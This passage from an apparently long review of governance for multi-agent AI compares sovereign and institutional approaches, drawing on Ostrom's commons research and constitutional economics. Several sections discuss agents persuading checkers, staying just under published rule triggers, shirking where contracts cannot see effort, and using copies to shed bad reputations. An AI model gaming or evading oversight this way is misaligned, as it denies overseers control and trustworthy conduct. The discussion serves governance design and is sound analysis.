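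Some critics think a clever enough agent would talk its way past any checker. Krier compares this to thinking that a fast enough car can ignore a speed bump. An agent that can send only a yes or a no seems to have little room to persuade, but limiting messages helps less when the checker has to read a contract or a research paper. It also does little to prevent the secret bargains between superintelligences that Yudkowsky fears.

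*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes seven principles for the constitution, drawn from research on how human groups cooperate and produce knowledge. Its running example is a scientific journal whose authors, reviewers and editors are AI agents.

| Principle | Possible rule for the journal | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute to what you use | Operators earn credits by reviewing and spend them on submissions | Shallow reviews, or trading of favours |
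| Accountable authority | Editors must perform well, and authors can appeal | Established editors accumulate power |
| Separate functions | Judge soundness apart from importance | The separate parts coordinate poorly |
| Independent perspectives | Reviewers use different models and judge before conferring | Reviewers share errors all the same |
| Criticism and correction | Papers stay open to challenge, and successful challenges earn rewards | Strategic or pointless challenges |
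| Human direction | People set goals and agents choose methods | Agents chase whatever is measurable |
| Learning and adaptation | Compare rules by experiment and revise them | Informal habits undermine the formal rules |

People would keep authority over goals and acceptable risks, but Törnberg adds that those who hold this authority must be accountable to the people it affects. An agent's operator would be responsible for what the agent does. The operator can copy or replace the agent at will, so the agent's reputation does little to constrain it.

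Running MoltJournal, a journal of this kind that applies five of the seven principles, gives Törnberg a stake in the idea. But the paper treats all seven as hypotheses, since what works for people may not work for AI agents. They are easier to test on agents, because a researcher can put matched populations under different rules, which nobody can do with countries.

### Whose values would one system follow?

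Another argument for polycentric governance is that people want different things. Even if engineers could make a single AI do exactly what they intended, someone would have to decide which of those things it should pursue.

*Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that much alignment research rests on an unstated assumption, which it calls the Axiom of Rational Convergence. The axiom is that rational, unbiased people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. Yudkowsky's ideal of an AI that wants what humanity would want on reflection depends on something like this. The paper rejects the axiom because deep disagreements seem to persist even when people have more education, information and time to think.

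They think courts, legislatures and habits of compromise can hold societies together even without shared values. Someone who loses in court can accept the judge's ruling because they accept the procedure. They want AI to fit into this patchwork of institutions. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be unacceptable from a technical support assistant, so one system with a single standard for both would have to be bland enough for technical support.

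They therefore want AI systems to know more about their setting and to keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. Communities would shape the norms of the systems they use, and users, developers, platforms and regulators would each hold some of the authority. They worry most that one person, company, AI or tight coalition could gain overwhelming power.

They also argue that preventing human extinction, even if it matters more than all this, is itself a collective project. People with different values must agree on who bears the early burdens, and someone must stop participants from free-riding.

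The argument from plural values doesn't rule out a sovereign on its own. People who keep disagreeing now might agree if they were ideally informed. Bostrom's singleton could also let communities live by their own norms and enforce only a few common rules. To rule out a sovereign, Leibo and colleagues must also argue that whoever chose those rules would probably impose their own values, with nobody able to stop them. They do warn that the search for a single correct set of values may become coercive, and that danger is more serious with a singleton because nothing outside it could check its power.

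They also go further than the case for institutions requires by treating even standards of evidence as norms that vary between cultures. Yet a court that settles disputes between agents from different communities needs some agreed way to establish what the agents did.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) blames institutions more than disagreement for misalignment. Someone may use a social network because they want meaningful connection, but the recommendation system measures only "engagement", the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. The AI can do exactly what its operator wants and still keep the user scrolling without that connection. The paper concludes that people must align AI systems and institutions at the same time.

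They argue that a ranking of someone's preferences can't distinguish a value from an addiction or a passing fad. This is a problem for the equal-budget auction, where an agent might bid for whatever its user keeps choosing. (Matija Franklin and Iason Gabriel contributed to both papers.) They propose instead a structured description of what people care about and why, though they say this is still mostly theoretical. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a value, and Leibo and colleagues give reasons to expect conflict over that decision.

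### Gaming the rules, and making them

Agents can learn a fixed limit and stay just under it. If a market halts agents that make 1,000 trades a minute, an agent can make 999. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, therefore proposes keeping the exact triggers secret and varying them. Pierucci and colleagues instead want a public manifest, so that agents can foresee penalties and outsiders can check whether the rules are fair.

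Agents can learn to evade a rule if its trigger is published, but a secret rule deters poorly and is hard to appeal against. One compromise is to publish what is forbidden and keep secret which transactions will be checked, as tax authorities do with audits.

Rule-makers pose a harder problem. Pierucci and colleagues accept that their approach moves the alignment problem from designing agents to designing institutions. The market in *Distributional AGI Safety* needs a central register of identities and some central enforcement. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful people, or the patchwork of agents itself, could capture this machinery and use it as a weapon. It calls for accountable, incorruptible governors but doesn't explain how to get them. Krier also grants that agents can game the institution that governs them, and that human institutions decay.

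The main objection to a sovereign applies here too, on a smaller scale. Defenders of polycentric institutions have to answer that some other body could notice the capture and reverse it. A market with one register and one enforcer has no such body, however many agents trade in it.

### Good rules still need good agents

Some limits apply however well people write the rules. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) cites a theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent each know privately what a bag of coffee is worth to their own side, and will bluff if that gets a better deal. In general, no rules can ensure at once that the agents trade whenever the buyer values the coffee more, that neither expects to lose by taking part, and that no outsider has to subsidise the deal.

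In a standard example, the buyer's and seller's valuations are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The best possible rules allow a sale only if the buyer's valuation is at least $25 above the seller's, and the two sides lose about 16% of the possible gains on average. These missed trades are more an inefficiency than a danger.

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that contracts can't anticipate everything. A contract that can't distinguish two situations has to set the same terms for both, even when the best action differs. The paper proves that selfish agents will then fall short of the best joint outcome under any rules the contract's language can express. But the proof assumes that, whatever the rules, there are situations where selfish agents wouldn't settle on any of the best outcomes. The shortfall follows almost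 immediately from this assumption, so the main question is how often the assumption holds.

Their experiments show one case in which it does. Pairs of AI agents played a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player version of the pot game, in which each agent chose whether to cooperate and also how much effort to make. An enforced contract could penalise a refusal to cooperate, but it couldn't see effort. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's, and left a third set with their default behaviour. Averaged over five models, the scores were as follows, with 100% for the best joint outcome:

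| Agents | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| Default | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Group-minded | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Selfish agents under an enforced contract mostly cooperated, but put in less effort where the contract couldn't enforce it. When the researchers removed the hidden choice of effort, the gap between selfish and group-minded agents fell from about 60 percentage points to 16, and the remaining gap could have been due to chance. Rules produced most of the cooperation when they could cover everything that mattered, but good dispositions mattered most when some important behavior fell outside the rules.

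The middle row supports institutions more than the paper's title suggests. Agents with their default behaviour did badly without a contract and well with one, even when it was unenforced. For those models, the contract made up most of the difference.

Letting agents write their own rules does not guarantee good rules. In a second experiment, agents sharing a fishing pond wrote their own contracts and often set catch limits far below what the pond could sustain. When a contract was provably inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12.2% of rounds.

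Huang and colleagues acknowledge that one selfish agent can exploit a group-minded population and cause it to collapse, so such a population needs a way to identify and exclude bad actors. Their group-minded agents were ordinary models with an added instruction, which a dishonest owner could delete.

Most holders of the institutional view accept that safety needs both aligned models and institutions. Krier calls model alignment necessary but arguably insufficient, and *Distributional AGI Safety* requires every agent in its market to be individually aligned. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Huang, Truong and colleagues ask researchers to test a model together with the institution it works in, and they want sanctions to be legitimate, proportionate and reversible. Some of them also worked on *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, so the two titles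 reflect one position. The agreement is less independent than the number of papers suggests, because Krier and Simon Osindero each contributed to three of the works on the institutional side.

Pierucci and colleagues are the partial exception. They present the governance graph as a complement to training, yet they design it so that complying is in an agent's interest whatever its goals are, even if it prefers to deceive. The hidden-effort experiment is evidence against relying on this design, because conduct that the Oracle doesn't detect can't be penalized.

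If every agent must have good dispositions, institutions still depend on solving alignment, which Yudkowsky considers far from solved. Institutions can lower the standard that each agent has to meet. If one agent in a hundred misbehaves, it loses its deposit and the rest carry on. But that works only if the others can contain the damage, and a fine doesn't help if an agent's first offence is a catastrophe.

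## What does research on shared resources show about self-government?

Many of the rules people now propose for AI agents come from research on farmers, herders and fishers. Pierucci and colleagues, for example, wrote their rulebook in a grammar that Elinor Ostrom helped devise while studying how villages manage common-pool resources. These are resources such as fisheries, forests and canals, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is no longer available to others.

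In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a resource will ruin it. He imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal gets the whole profit from it but bears only part of the cost of overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals. *Reflections on the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) treats two such herders as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by overgrazing, whatever the other does, so both overgraze and end up with nothing.

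Some policy analysts concluded that only the state could save a shared pasture, and others that only private ownership could. In the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom argued that both claims were too sweeping. The suspects in the prisoner's dilemma can't change the district attorney's terms because they are in jail, but herders can talk and agree on new rules. Ostrom asked why some groups avoid ruining the resources they share and others don't. To answer, she drew on field studies by anthropologists, historians, economists and others, who mostly hadn't read each other's work.

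### Water in Valencia

Farmers near Valencia, Spain, share the water of the Turia River. Rain is scarce, the river's flow varies greatly, and over 80% of the farms are smaller than a hectare. Farmers there have met to set their own water rules for at least 550 years, and probably for close to 1,000.

In most years water is low for part of the season, and the farms along each canal then get water in a fixed order from head to tail. When their turn comes, farmers open their gates and take as much as their crops need, provided they don't waste any. Those who aren't ready wait for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops in greatest need get water first, and the canal's officials decide how long each farmer may have it.

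The fixed order makes cheating easy to see, because the next farmer in line is waiting by the canal. Paid guards also patrol the canal, and the farmers watch the guards. The farmers on each canal elect a chief officer, called the syndic, who must farm land there. Every Thursday the syndics of seven canals sit as a water court outside the cathedral. They hear disputes without lawyers and decide at once. The syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part.

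Records of fines survive from Castellón, which had a very similar system. They list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to take water out of turn, or 25,000 chances in total. The roughly 200 recorded thefts amount to 0.8% of these. Even if the guards missed three thefts in every four, the true rate would have been about 3%. Yet the usual fine was a few pennies, far below what the rules allowed.

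A system's long life doesn't prove that it is efficient. When Maass and Anderson compared the efficiency of the Spanish systems, leaving out the cost of water and administration, Valencia's ranked last. Alicante's, where farmers buy and sell the right to an hour of water, ranked first.

### Nets in Mawelle

The fishers of Mawelle, in southern Sri Lanka, also had ingenious rules, but they still overcrowded their fishery. Crews of eight or more hauled in half-mile nets from the beach. The beach had room for two nets at a time, and the first haul of the morning was usually the best, so the fishers put the nets in a sequence that gave each its turn at the best place and hour. The anthropologist Paul Alexander, whose fieldwork Ostrom relies on, saw no dispute about the order of the nets in two years there, although three men were murdered in the village during that time.

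The sequence shared out turns, but it didn't limit the number of nets. Each net had eight shares. With 20 nets, a fisher with one share received 1/160 of the year's catch. If two sons split that share, each would receive 1/320. If one son kept the share and the other joined a new net, there would be 168 shares and each son would receive 1/168, nearly twice as much. The family gained even if the new net added no fish to the total, because the gain came out of everyone else's catch.

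A 1933 law limited the number of nets to the 32 then in use, but officials didn't enforce it. A new road and an ice factory raised the price of fresh fish, and by 1945 there were 71 nets. Many fishers petitioned for a limit, and in 1946 an official agreed to stop at 77. In the 1960s two faction leaders used their political connections to register 24 more. The other fishers tried to keep the new nets out by restarting the sequence before their turn came, which led to a brawl at sea. Police stayed for weeks to make sure the newcomers got their turn.

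The official list now had 108 nets, though 20 or 30 would have been enough. In 1971 the average net was used only seven times.

The Mawelle fishers understood the problem and could write good rules, but they couldn't keep anyone out as long as politicians could overrule them. The case complicates arguments both for and against central authority, because officials wrecked the fishery by interfering, yet an honest official who enforced the 1933 limit might have saved it.

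### Eight design principles

Ostrom drew eight "design principles" from long-lived institutions in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the Philippines. The detailed rules differ from place to place, but these features recur:

1. The group knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends. Otherwise outsiders can take whatever the members save, and the members have little reason to hold back.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people contribute is in keeping with what they take. In the Spanish systems, those who receive the most water also pay the most.
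3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them. They see first-hand where a rule doesn't fit.
4. Those who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to them. Users who monitor also learn whether their neighbours are complying, which they need to know before they decide to go on complying.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences. A small fine reminds a normally honest person of the rule without making an enemy.
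6. Disputes have a quick and cheap remedy. Even a rule that every household must send one person for a day's work leaves room for argument. If nobody can rule on whether a child counts, soon everyone will send a child.
7. Governments let the users make their own rules. Otherwise anyone who loses locally can go over the neighbours' heads, as the faction leaders did at Mawelle.
8. When the resource is part of a larger system, so are the institutions. Farmers on a side canal settle their own affairs, and a wider body deals with the main canal.

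Several of these principles support a conditional promise, in which each user agrees to follow the rules as long as most others do, except in a dire emergency. Monitoring lets users check whether most others are still following the rules. Light penalties allow for emergencies. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a guard once caught thirty people, some of them heads of leading households, cutting poles before the official opening day. They thought the headman had set the date too late to save their vegetables. The village fined them, but took the fine as a donation to the school.

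Ostrom checked the principles against fourteen cases or groups of cases. The robust institutions had every principle that applied to them, while none of the failures had more than three. Ostrom called the three cases in between fragile. One was Alanya, a Turkish fishery that the opening chapter presents as a success. Its fishers draw lots for fishing spots and move along one place each day, but they have no way to limit how many people fish.

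The score is less impressive than it looks because Ostrom derived the principles from most of the robust cases, so they were bound to fit those cases. The failures and fragile cases provide better evidence, as does a group of Californian groundwater basins where well owners began with two of the principles, later adopted the rest and ended a ruinous competition to pump water.

### What talk and fines did in the laboratory

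Experimenters built a small commons in the laboratory because field studies can't show what the same people would have done under different rules. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested whether players could keep agreements that no outsider enforced.

Eight players each received 10 or 25 tokens per round. A token in an outside investment earned 5 cents. A token in the shared resource earned 23 − 0.25*X* cents, where *X* was the number of tokens that all eight put in. The group did best when *X* was 36 and each token earned 14 cents. But each extra token lowered the return on every token in the resource, and the player who added it bore only part of that loss. Selfish players would therefore put in 8 tokens each, for a total of 64. Each token would then earn 7 cents, and the group would get only about 40% of the possible gain over the outside investment.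 Above 72 tokens, the resource paid less than the outside investment, so players with 25 tokens each could do more damage.

Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, summarises the results:

| What players could do | Tokens each | Share of possible gain | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest only | 10 | 37% | – |
| Invest only | 25 | −3% | – |
| Talk before each round | 10 | Close to 100% | 5% |
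| Talk before each round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fine each other, without talking | 25 | 39%, before the cost of fines | – |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 25 | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fines | – |
| Choose their own plan and fines (four groups) | 25 | 93% | 4% |
| Same choice, but no agreement (two groups) | 25 | 56% | 42% |

Players were indignant when someone broke a promise. They couldn't tell who had done it, but a remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" often got the offender to keep to the agreement again. Standard game theory had predicted that talk would change nothing, since nobody had to keep a promise.

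Fines were nearly useless when players could not talk to each other. A player could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents, and players did so far more often than theory predicted. Most fines hit those who had overused the resource. A few seem to have been blind revenge by players who had been fined, aimed at those who had invested least in the resource. The fees and fines used up the gains.

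Among groups whose players each had 25 tokens, those that chose their own fines came closest to the ideal result. But only six groups had that choice, and the four that reached an agreement may have been more cooperative to begin with. The experiment therefore gives better evidence for the effect of talking, which the experimenters controlled, than for the effect of self-chosen rules.

A later experiment supports that reading. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, compared informal agreements with peer punishment in a game with nonlinear costs and benefits, like those in many real commons. Punishment did not increase cooperation or yield, whether or not players could also make agreements. Agreements worked significantly better, and Cason and Gangadharan concluded that punishment was unnecessary.

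The players' overuse may not depend on anything uniquely human. Ostrom describes a 1997 study in which Peter Deadman programmed simple artificial agents with rules of thumb like those the players reported. Without communication, the agents also increased their use of the resource until returns collapsed, pulled back, and then increased it again.

### Do the principles hold up in more cases?

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies that tested the principles directly or indirectly. It found the principles well supported but split three of them in two. For example, it treats clear membership and clear resource boundaries as separate conditions, because a group may know exactly who its members are without knowing where its fish stock ends.

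Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, used a method called qualitative comparative analysis to record which of the eight principles each of 69 fishing, irrigation and forestry cases met, and to look for combinations that went with success. Rules that fitted local conditions, and a fair balance between what people put in and took out, mattered for all three kinds of resource. The importance of some other principles depended on the resource. Clear membership mattered more when the resource moved about, as fish do, and monitoring mattered more when it stayed put, as forests do.

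These reviews add many cases, but they share a problem with the original work. Ostrom picked the long-lived institutions because they had lasted. Suppose 100 villages adopted all eight principles and 90 of them failed. A researcher who visited the ten survivors would find all eight principles in every one. Including known failures helps, but nobody has a list of every village that tried.

It is also hard to tell whether good rules cause people to restrain themselves. Villagers who already trust one another may find it easier both to write good rules and to show restraint, so an effect of trust could be mistaken for an effect of the rules. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem when experimenters assign the rules, but a few dozen rounds among students or other participants with a few dollars at stake are very different from managing irrigation for 550 years.

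The evidence is also limited in scale. The largest case in *Governing the Commons* had about 15,000 users, and none crossed a national border. Ostrom thought that Hardin's model predicted well for large resources whose users never communicate, and gave the collapse of the Pacific sardine and the Antarctic blue whale as examples. Some successful users also depended on the state. The Californian well owners, for example, relied on government surveys of the basins and on a court that could approve their settlement.

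Ostrom's principles also define success mainly by what happens to the resource and its users. A cartel of coffee suppliers could have clear membership, accountable monitors, graduated fines and quick settlement of disputes. It would meet most of Ostrom's standards for good governance while charging its customers higher prices.

### From one village to a whole system

Ostrom concluded that community self-government was likely to last only inside a wider polycentric system, as McGinnis (2016) notes in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*. But lasting self-government in one village doesn't show that the wider system works well for everyone in it.

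In McGinnis's ideal, overlapping authorities adjust to one another and produce a stable order that works efficiently at every scale and leaves room for self-government. Real systems fall short of this in six typical ways, most of which Ostrom's cases can illustrate.

- **Structural inequities:** some groups find it much easier than others to organise and be heard. In Alicante, farmers need 1.8 hectares to vote in the water assembly, and 63% of the farms are smaller than one hectare.
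- **Incremental bias:** the system favours small changes over large ones. Ostrom notes that users whose rules work fairly well have little reason to look for better ones.
- **High complexity:** people can't tell which official to blame for a bad result, so it becomes harder to remove those who perform badly.
- **Structural fissures:** deep divisions separate the groups. At Bodrum in Turkey, small boats, trawlers, charter boats, spear-fishers and others all wanted different things from the same water.
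- **Coordination failures:** the separate bodies don't act together. The fishing cooperatives in the nearby Bay of Izmir each spoke for one group of fishers, and no wider body could settle conflicts between them.
- **Lack of normative clarity:** there is no agreed standard for judging the whole. The least efficient Spanish irrigation system is also one of the most durable, and whether that makes it a success depends on what one values.

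McGinnis still defends polycentric governance, because people who suffer from one authority's failures can try another. There is some evidence about whole systems too. In studies of American cities, residents of more polycentric areas felt safer and were happier with relations between police and the community. But McGinnis adds that one arrangement is rarely best on every measure, and organising takes time and money that some groups don't have.

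### Do the conditions carry over to AI agents?

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) proposes using Ostrom's principles to align AI agents inside firms. In its model, the principles act as "alignment operators", which change the agents' payoffs so that cooperation benefits them. The model counts AI agents separately from human staff because different pressures may determine which of them spread. The model is useful for describing the problem, but Valencia's rules worked under conditions that AI agents may not meet.

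Membership doesn't stay stable if the members are the agents themselves, because software, unlike a farm in Valencia, can be copied. Suppose 20 firms with one agent each divide a daily allowance of credits equally among all registered agents. A firm that registers a second agent raises its share from 5% to 9.5%. If every firm does the same, each is back at 5% but has two agents to run, much as the fishers of Mawelle ended up with too many nets.

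Japanese villages gave rights in the common forest to households, so large families had no advantage, and a household needed the village's permission to split in two. The equivalent for AI would be one allowance for each principal, however many agents it runs. That works among firms that know each other. On the open internet, someone would have to check that 50 apparent customers aren't one company, and Reid and colleagues judged the identity systems for this largely immature.

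Mutual monitoring that takes little effort is easier to build, at least for actions that a computer can count. A shared service can log every credit an agent spends, and the next agent in a queue can notice a delay as easily as the next farmer on a canal can. It is much harder to judge whether two agents' messages amount to price-fixing, or whether an agent did its share of the work carefully. Firms may also refuse to show their logs to rivals. Farmers watched their neighbours because they wanted the water, so an agent's owner will need a similar reason to pay for monitoring.

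Repeated dealings discourage cheating only if the others can recognise the cheat next time. In the four-player token game, an agent that keeps its tokens while the others contribute gains 6 tokens once. If the others then exclude it, it loses 6 tokens per round, because it gets 10 instead of 16. Let *p* be the chance that each round leads to another in which the others still recognise the agent. The expected number of rounds of punishment is *p*/(1 − *p*), so cheating loses tokens on average only if *p* is above one half. If the owner can replace the agent with a copy under a new name, *p* falls to zero.

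Attaching the record to the owner, as Törnberg's proposal to hold operators responsible would do, solves part of this problem. But an owner can still change the model and keep the name, so that the new model inherits the old one's clean record. Copying also undermines graduated penalties. If 1,000 copies share a fault, all of them may commit a first offence at the same time. Counting offences by agent would let every copy off lightly, so the rules would have to count them by owner or by model. However, an owner can correct the fault in every copy at once, which a village cannot do with its farmers.

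Letting the users write the rules may not transfer easily to AI agents either. The farmers of Valencia revised their rules for centuries because they had to live with the results, but in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents that shared a fishing pond seldom renegotiated a contract that was plainly wasteful.

The remaining condition, a shared stake, is the hardest to create. Valencia's farmers had a lasting stake in their river because they couldn't move their land to another one. An AI agent may have no lasting interest in the resource it uses, though its principal may. Firms that will depend on the same register of fraudulent sellers for years have good reason to keep it accurate, but a firm that needs it for one afternoon doesn't. That firm could lose a deposit if caught breaking a rule, but the deposit doesn't make it care whether the register still works next year.

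## What does constitutional economics say about who should decide what?

Constitutional economics studies agreements about how a group will decide, rather than what it will decide. For example, firms that share a register can agree on who may change its rules, even if they share it only briefly.

The founding text of constitutional economics is *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. They asked which rules for choosing policies a self-interested person would accept in advance. Until then, economists had mostly asked which policy was best for society.

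### Choosing the rules before the game

Suppose an unclear order, like the one for coffee, costs someone $100 unless the buyer spends $10 on checking it. A firm that only buys would like suppliers to pay for every mistake, but then no buyer would bother to check. A firm that expects to buy half the time and sell half the time would lose an average of $50 per unclear order under that rule. If buyers had to pay for mistakes instead, they would check, and the firm's average cost would fall to $5, so it would choose this rule out of self-interest alone.

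Buchanan and Tullock think that people choosing a constitution don't know how often they will be on the losing side, because the rules will apply for years to issues that nobody can foresee. They compare this to players discussing the rules of a game before it starts. The players may disagree about how a rule would work, but none of them yet knows which rule would favour their own hand.

The argument fails when people know their position. Buchanan and Tullock concede that a dominant group has no economic reason to give everyone else an equal say, and that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into permanent camps. They also leave open how a group should choose the rule for choosing its rules, and simply assume that everyone must agree at that stage.

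Firms are therefore more likely to agree on rules for their AI agents before they know whose agents will have the advantage. Ten firms with similar models might all accept an independent court for disputes between their agents, but a firm that already knows its agents will outbargain everyone else's has much less reason to accept one.

### How many of 100 must agree?

When a group makes decisions collectively, each member risks being harmed by what the others decide, and reaching agreement takes time and effort. Requiring more members to consent makes harmful decisions rarer, but it also increases the time and effort needed to agree.

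Buchanan and Tullock drew these costs as curves without formulas, but simple formulas can illustrate the trade-off. In a group of 100, let *k* be the number who must agree. Suppose decisions impose harm of (100 − *k*)²/100 on those outside the agreeing group, and the cost of deciding is *k*²/50. Requiring one more person to agree prevents about (100 − *k*)/50 of harm and adds about *k*/25 to the cost of deciding. The total of harm and cost is lowest when these two amounts are equal, which happens when 100 − *k* = 2*k*, so the best *k* is about 33.

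Now suppose AI makes bargaining eight times cheaper, so that the cost of deciding is *k*²/400. The best *k* rises to 80.

| Consents needed | Harm | Cost of deciding | Total | Total with cheaper bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| 33 | 44.9 | 21.8 | 66.7 | 47.6 |
| 51 | 24.0 | 52.0 | 76.0 | 30.5 |
| 80 | 4.0 | 128.0 | 132.0 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 25.0 |

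More than half of the gain from lower bargaining costs comes from changing the rule. A group that kept its threshold at 33 would cut its total cost from 66.7 to 47.6, while a group that raised it to 80 would cut it to 20. Buchanan and Tullock argue in their chapter on unanimity that it would be best only if bargaining cost nothing, and their theory gives simple majority no special standing.

Lower bargaining costs can also make it worthwhile to decide together when it wasn't before. If everyone acting alone costs each member 60, no threshold is worthwhile at the old bargaining costs, but every threshold from 24 upwards is worthwhile at the new ones.

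These numbers assume that all members expect the same costs, and that AI cuts bargaining costs to an eighth at every threshold. The second assumption is doubtful. Buchanan and Tullock expect bargaining costs to rise sharply near unanimity, because each member can refuse to agree until the others hand over most of the gains. At lower thresholds, the others can replace a member who demands too much. AI might draft and compare proposals quickly, but it wouldn't take away anyone's power to hold out, and a skilled agent might use that power better than a person would. Some American cities weaken holdouts by letting a zoning exception go ahead unless the owners of 20% of the nearby property object.

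The share of members who must agree should also depend on what is being decided. Buchanan and Tullock would require near-unanimity for decisions that could take away people's property, and less agreement for routine services. A marketplace for agents might likewise let a third of its members change a message format but require far more to approve a power to seize deposits.

In the first row of the table, *k* is 1, so any member can act for everybody, as if anyone in town could order repairs to their own street at public expense. This is different from having a sovereign. A single ruler can decide with just as little effort, and most people would suffer less harm from one ruler than from 100. In a later chapter, Buchanan and Tullock grant that handing all decisions to one ruler could be perfectly rational if the common good were easy to determine and the ruler could be relied on to pursue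 it. An advocate of an aligned sovereign has to show that both conditions hold, so the argument again depends on whether anyone can build such a system.

### Two districts and one rule

The size of the group that decides matters as well as the threshold. A family's decisions about schooling affect its neighbours, its city and, very slightly, families on the other side of the country. Buchanan and Tullock would enlarge the group only as long as the harm from leaving people out exceeds the extra time and effort of deciding with them. In practice this favours the smallest unit that contains most of a decision's effects.

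The economist Wallace Oates gave this idea its standard form, the decentralization theorem, in 1972. Suppose two districts each decide how many hours a large payment by an AI agent must wait before it goes through. One district is full of traders and wants 2 hours. The other has many retired people who worry about fraud, and it wants 6. Each district's loss is the square of the difference between the rule it gets and the rule it wants. The best uniform rule, 4 hours, gives a total loss of (4 − 2)² + (6 − 4)² = 8, while letting each district set its own rule reduces the loss to zero.

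But thieves might use the faster district to rob people in the slower one. A uniform rule is better if it would prevent more than 8 units of harm that separate rules let through. Otherwise, the districts should still choose for themselves. The threshold is the loss from uniformity, which is half the square of the gap between the hours the two districts want. It would be only 2 if they wanted 3 and 5 hours, and 32 if they wanted 2 and 10.

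All this assumes that a central authority must treat both districts alike. If it could give each district its own rule and stop the thieves too, it would always do at least as well. *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (Oates, 2002) gives two reasons why it usually can't. A central agency has trouble learning what people want in each place, and political pressure for equal treatment makes it hard to act on that knowledge.

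Freedom to treat districts differently can also lead to favouritism. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024), a survey of research on how countries divide powers between levels of government, describes a model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate in which a randomly chosen representative decides for two districts. If there are no spillovers, the representative's own district gets the public services and the other gets none. Besley and Coate still find that local control is better when spillovers are weak and central control is better when they are strong. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) adds an exception for districts that would spend more on their own than under central control. Larger spillovers can then strengthen the case for local control, because each district benefits more from its neighbour's spending.

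A central authority can also correct a spillover without taking over the decision. In the four-player token game, a contributed token returns only 0.4 to its contributor. If a central fund added 1.5 tokens to each one, the pot would grow by 2.5 tokens and the contributor would get exactly one token back. Any larger top-up would make contributing profitable. In general, a fund that should cover a share *m* of all spending must add *m*/(1 − *m*) for every unit that others pay. Agrawal and colleagues point out that this top-up becomes infinite for very large spillovers, and the centre then has to provide the service itself. The fund must also know how far the effects spread to set the right top-up, so the information problem returns.

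### What could a central system know?

Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument about information in his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". Much of the knowledge needed to run an economy concerns particular times and places, such as which ship is sailing half empty, and is scattered among millions of people. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin economise without needing to know why. A central planner would have to gather all the relevant facts first.

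A sovereign AI could read far more reports than any ministry, so Hayek's argument is weaker if the difficulty is only the volume of facts. But some facts don't exist until people make a choice. A shopkeeper may not know how much a faster delivery is worth until someone offers one at a price. People also have reasons to mislead. Buchanan and Tullock note that anyone who bargains gains by hiding how much they want the deal. Better AI doesn't remove that motive, and it can help people write more convincing lies.

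Some evidence suggests that local authorities use knowledge that central ones lack. Agrawal and colleagues describe a reform in Bolivia that gave towns larger grants and more control over how to invest them, after which investment matched local needs more closely. In rural Malawi, village chiefs targeted subsidies more efficiently than a centralised method did.

Knowing more doesn't make local leaders fairer, though. Researchers in Pakistan compared centrally managed irrigation systems with those run by farmers' organisations. They found that more water was stolen under the farmers' organisations, and that its distribution favoured large landowners. These farmers governed themselves, as Valencia's do, but the biggest of them had taken control of the organisations.

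### The threat of leaving

People who dislike their town's decisions can move. In 1956 Charles Tiebout, who later helped define polycentric government, argued that people would sort themselves among towns according to the taxes and services they wanted, and that their moves would reveal preferences a national government could only guess at. Buchanan and Tullock add that being able to leave limits the damage from a bad decision, because nobody has to bear losses greater than the cost of moving.

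Tests of Tiebout's idea have had mixed results. Agrawal and colleagues report that people do move to places where toxic pollution has fallen. American metropolitan areas with more school districts have less variation in income within each district, as expected if people sort themselves among districts. But one long-run study found that communities had grown more alike over time, when sorting should have made them more different. In theoretical models, communities can settle into inefficient arrangements even when residents both move freely and vote on services.

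Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan (1980), in *The Power to Tax*, use exit differently, as a limit on taxation. They model government as a "Leviathan" that raises as much revenue as it can and keeps whatever it doesn't have to spend on services. The argument matters even if only some governments behave this way, because a constitution should protect people from those that do. If people can move freely among many governments, one that overtaxes loses its taxpayers. The fewer governments there are, the easier it is for them to agree not to compete.

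A government with something unique to offer, such as the sunny beaches or oil that Brennan and Buchanan mention, can still overcharge. A marketplace where AI agents trade would have a similar advantage if every important supplier were already there. A business could easily move its agents elsewhere, but losing access to those suppliers would be expensive.

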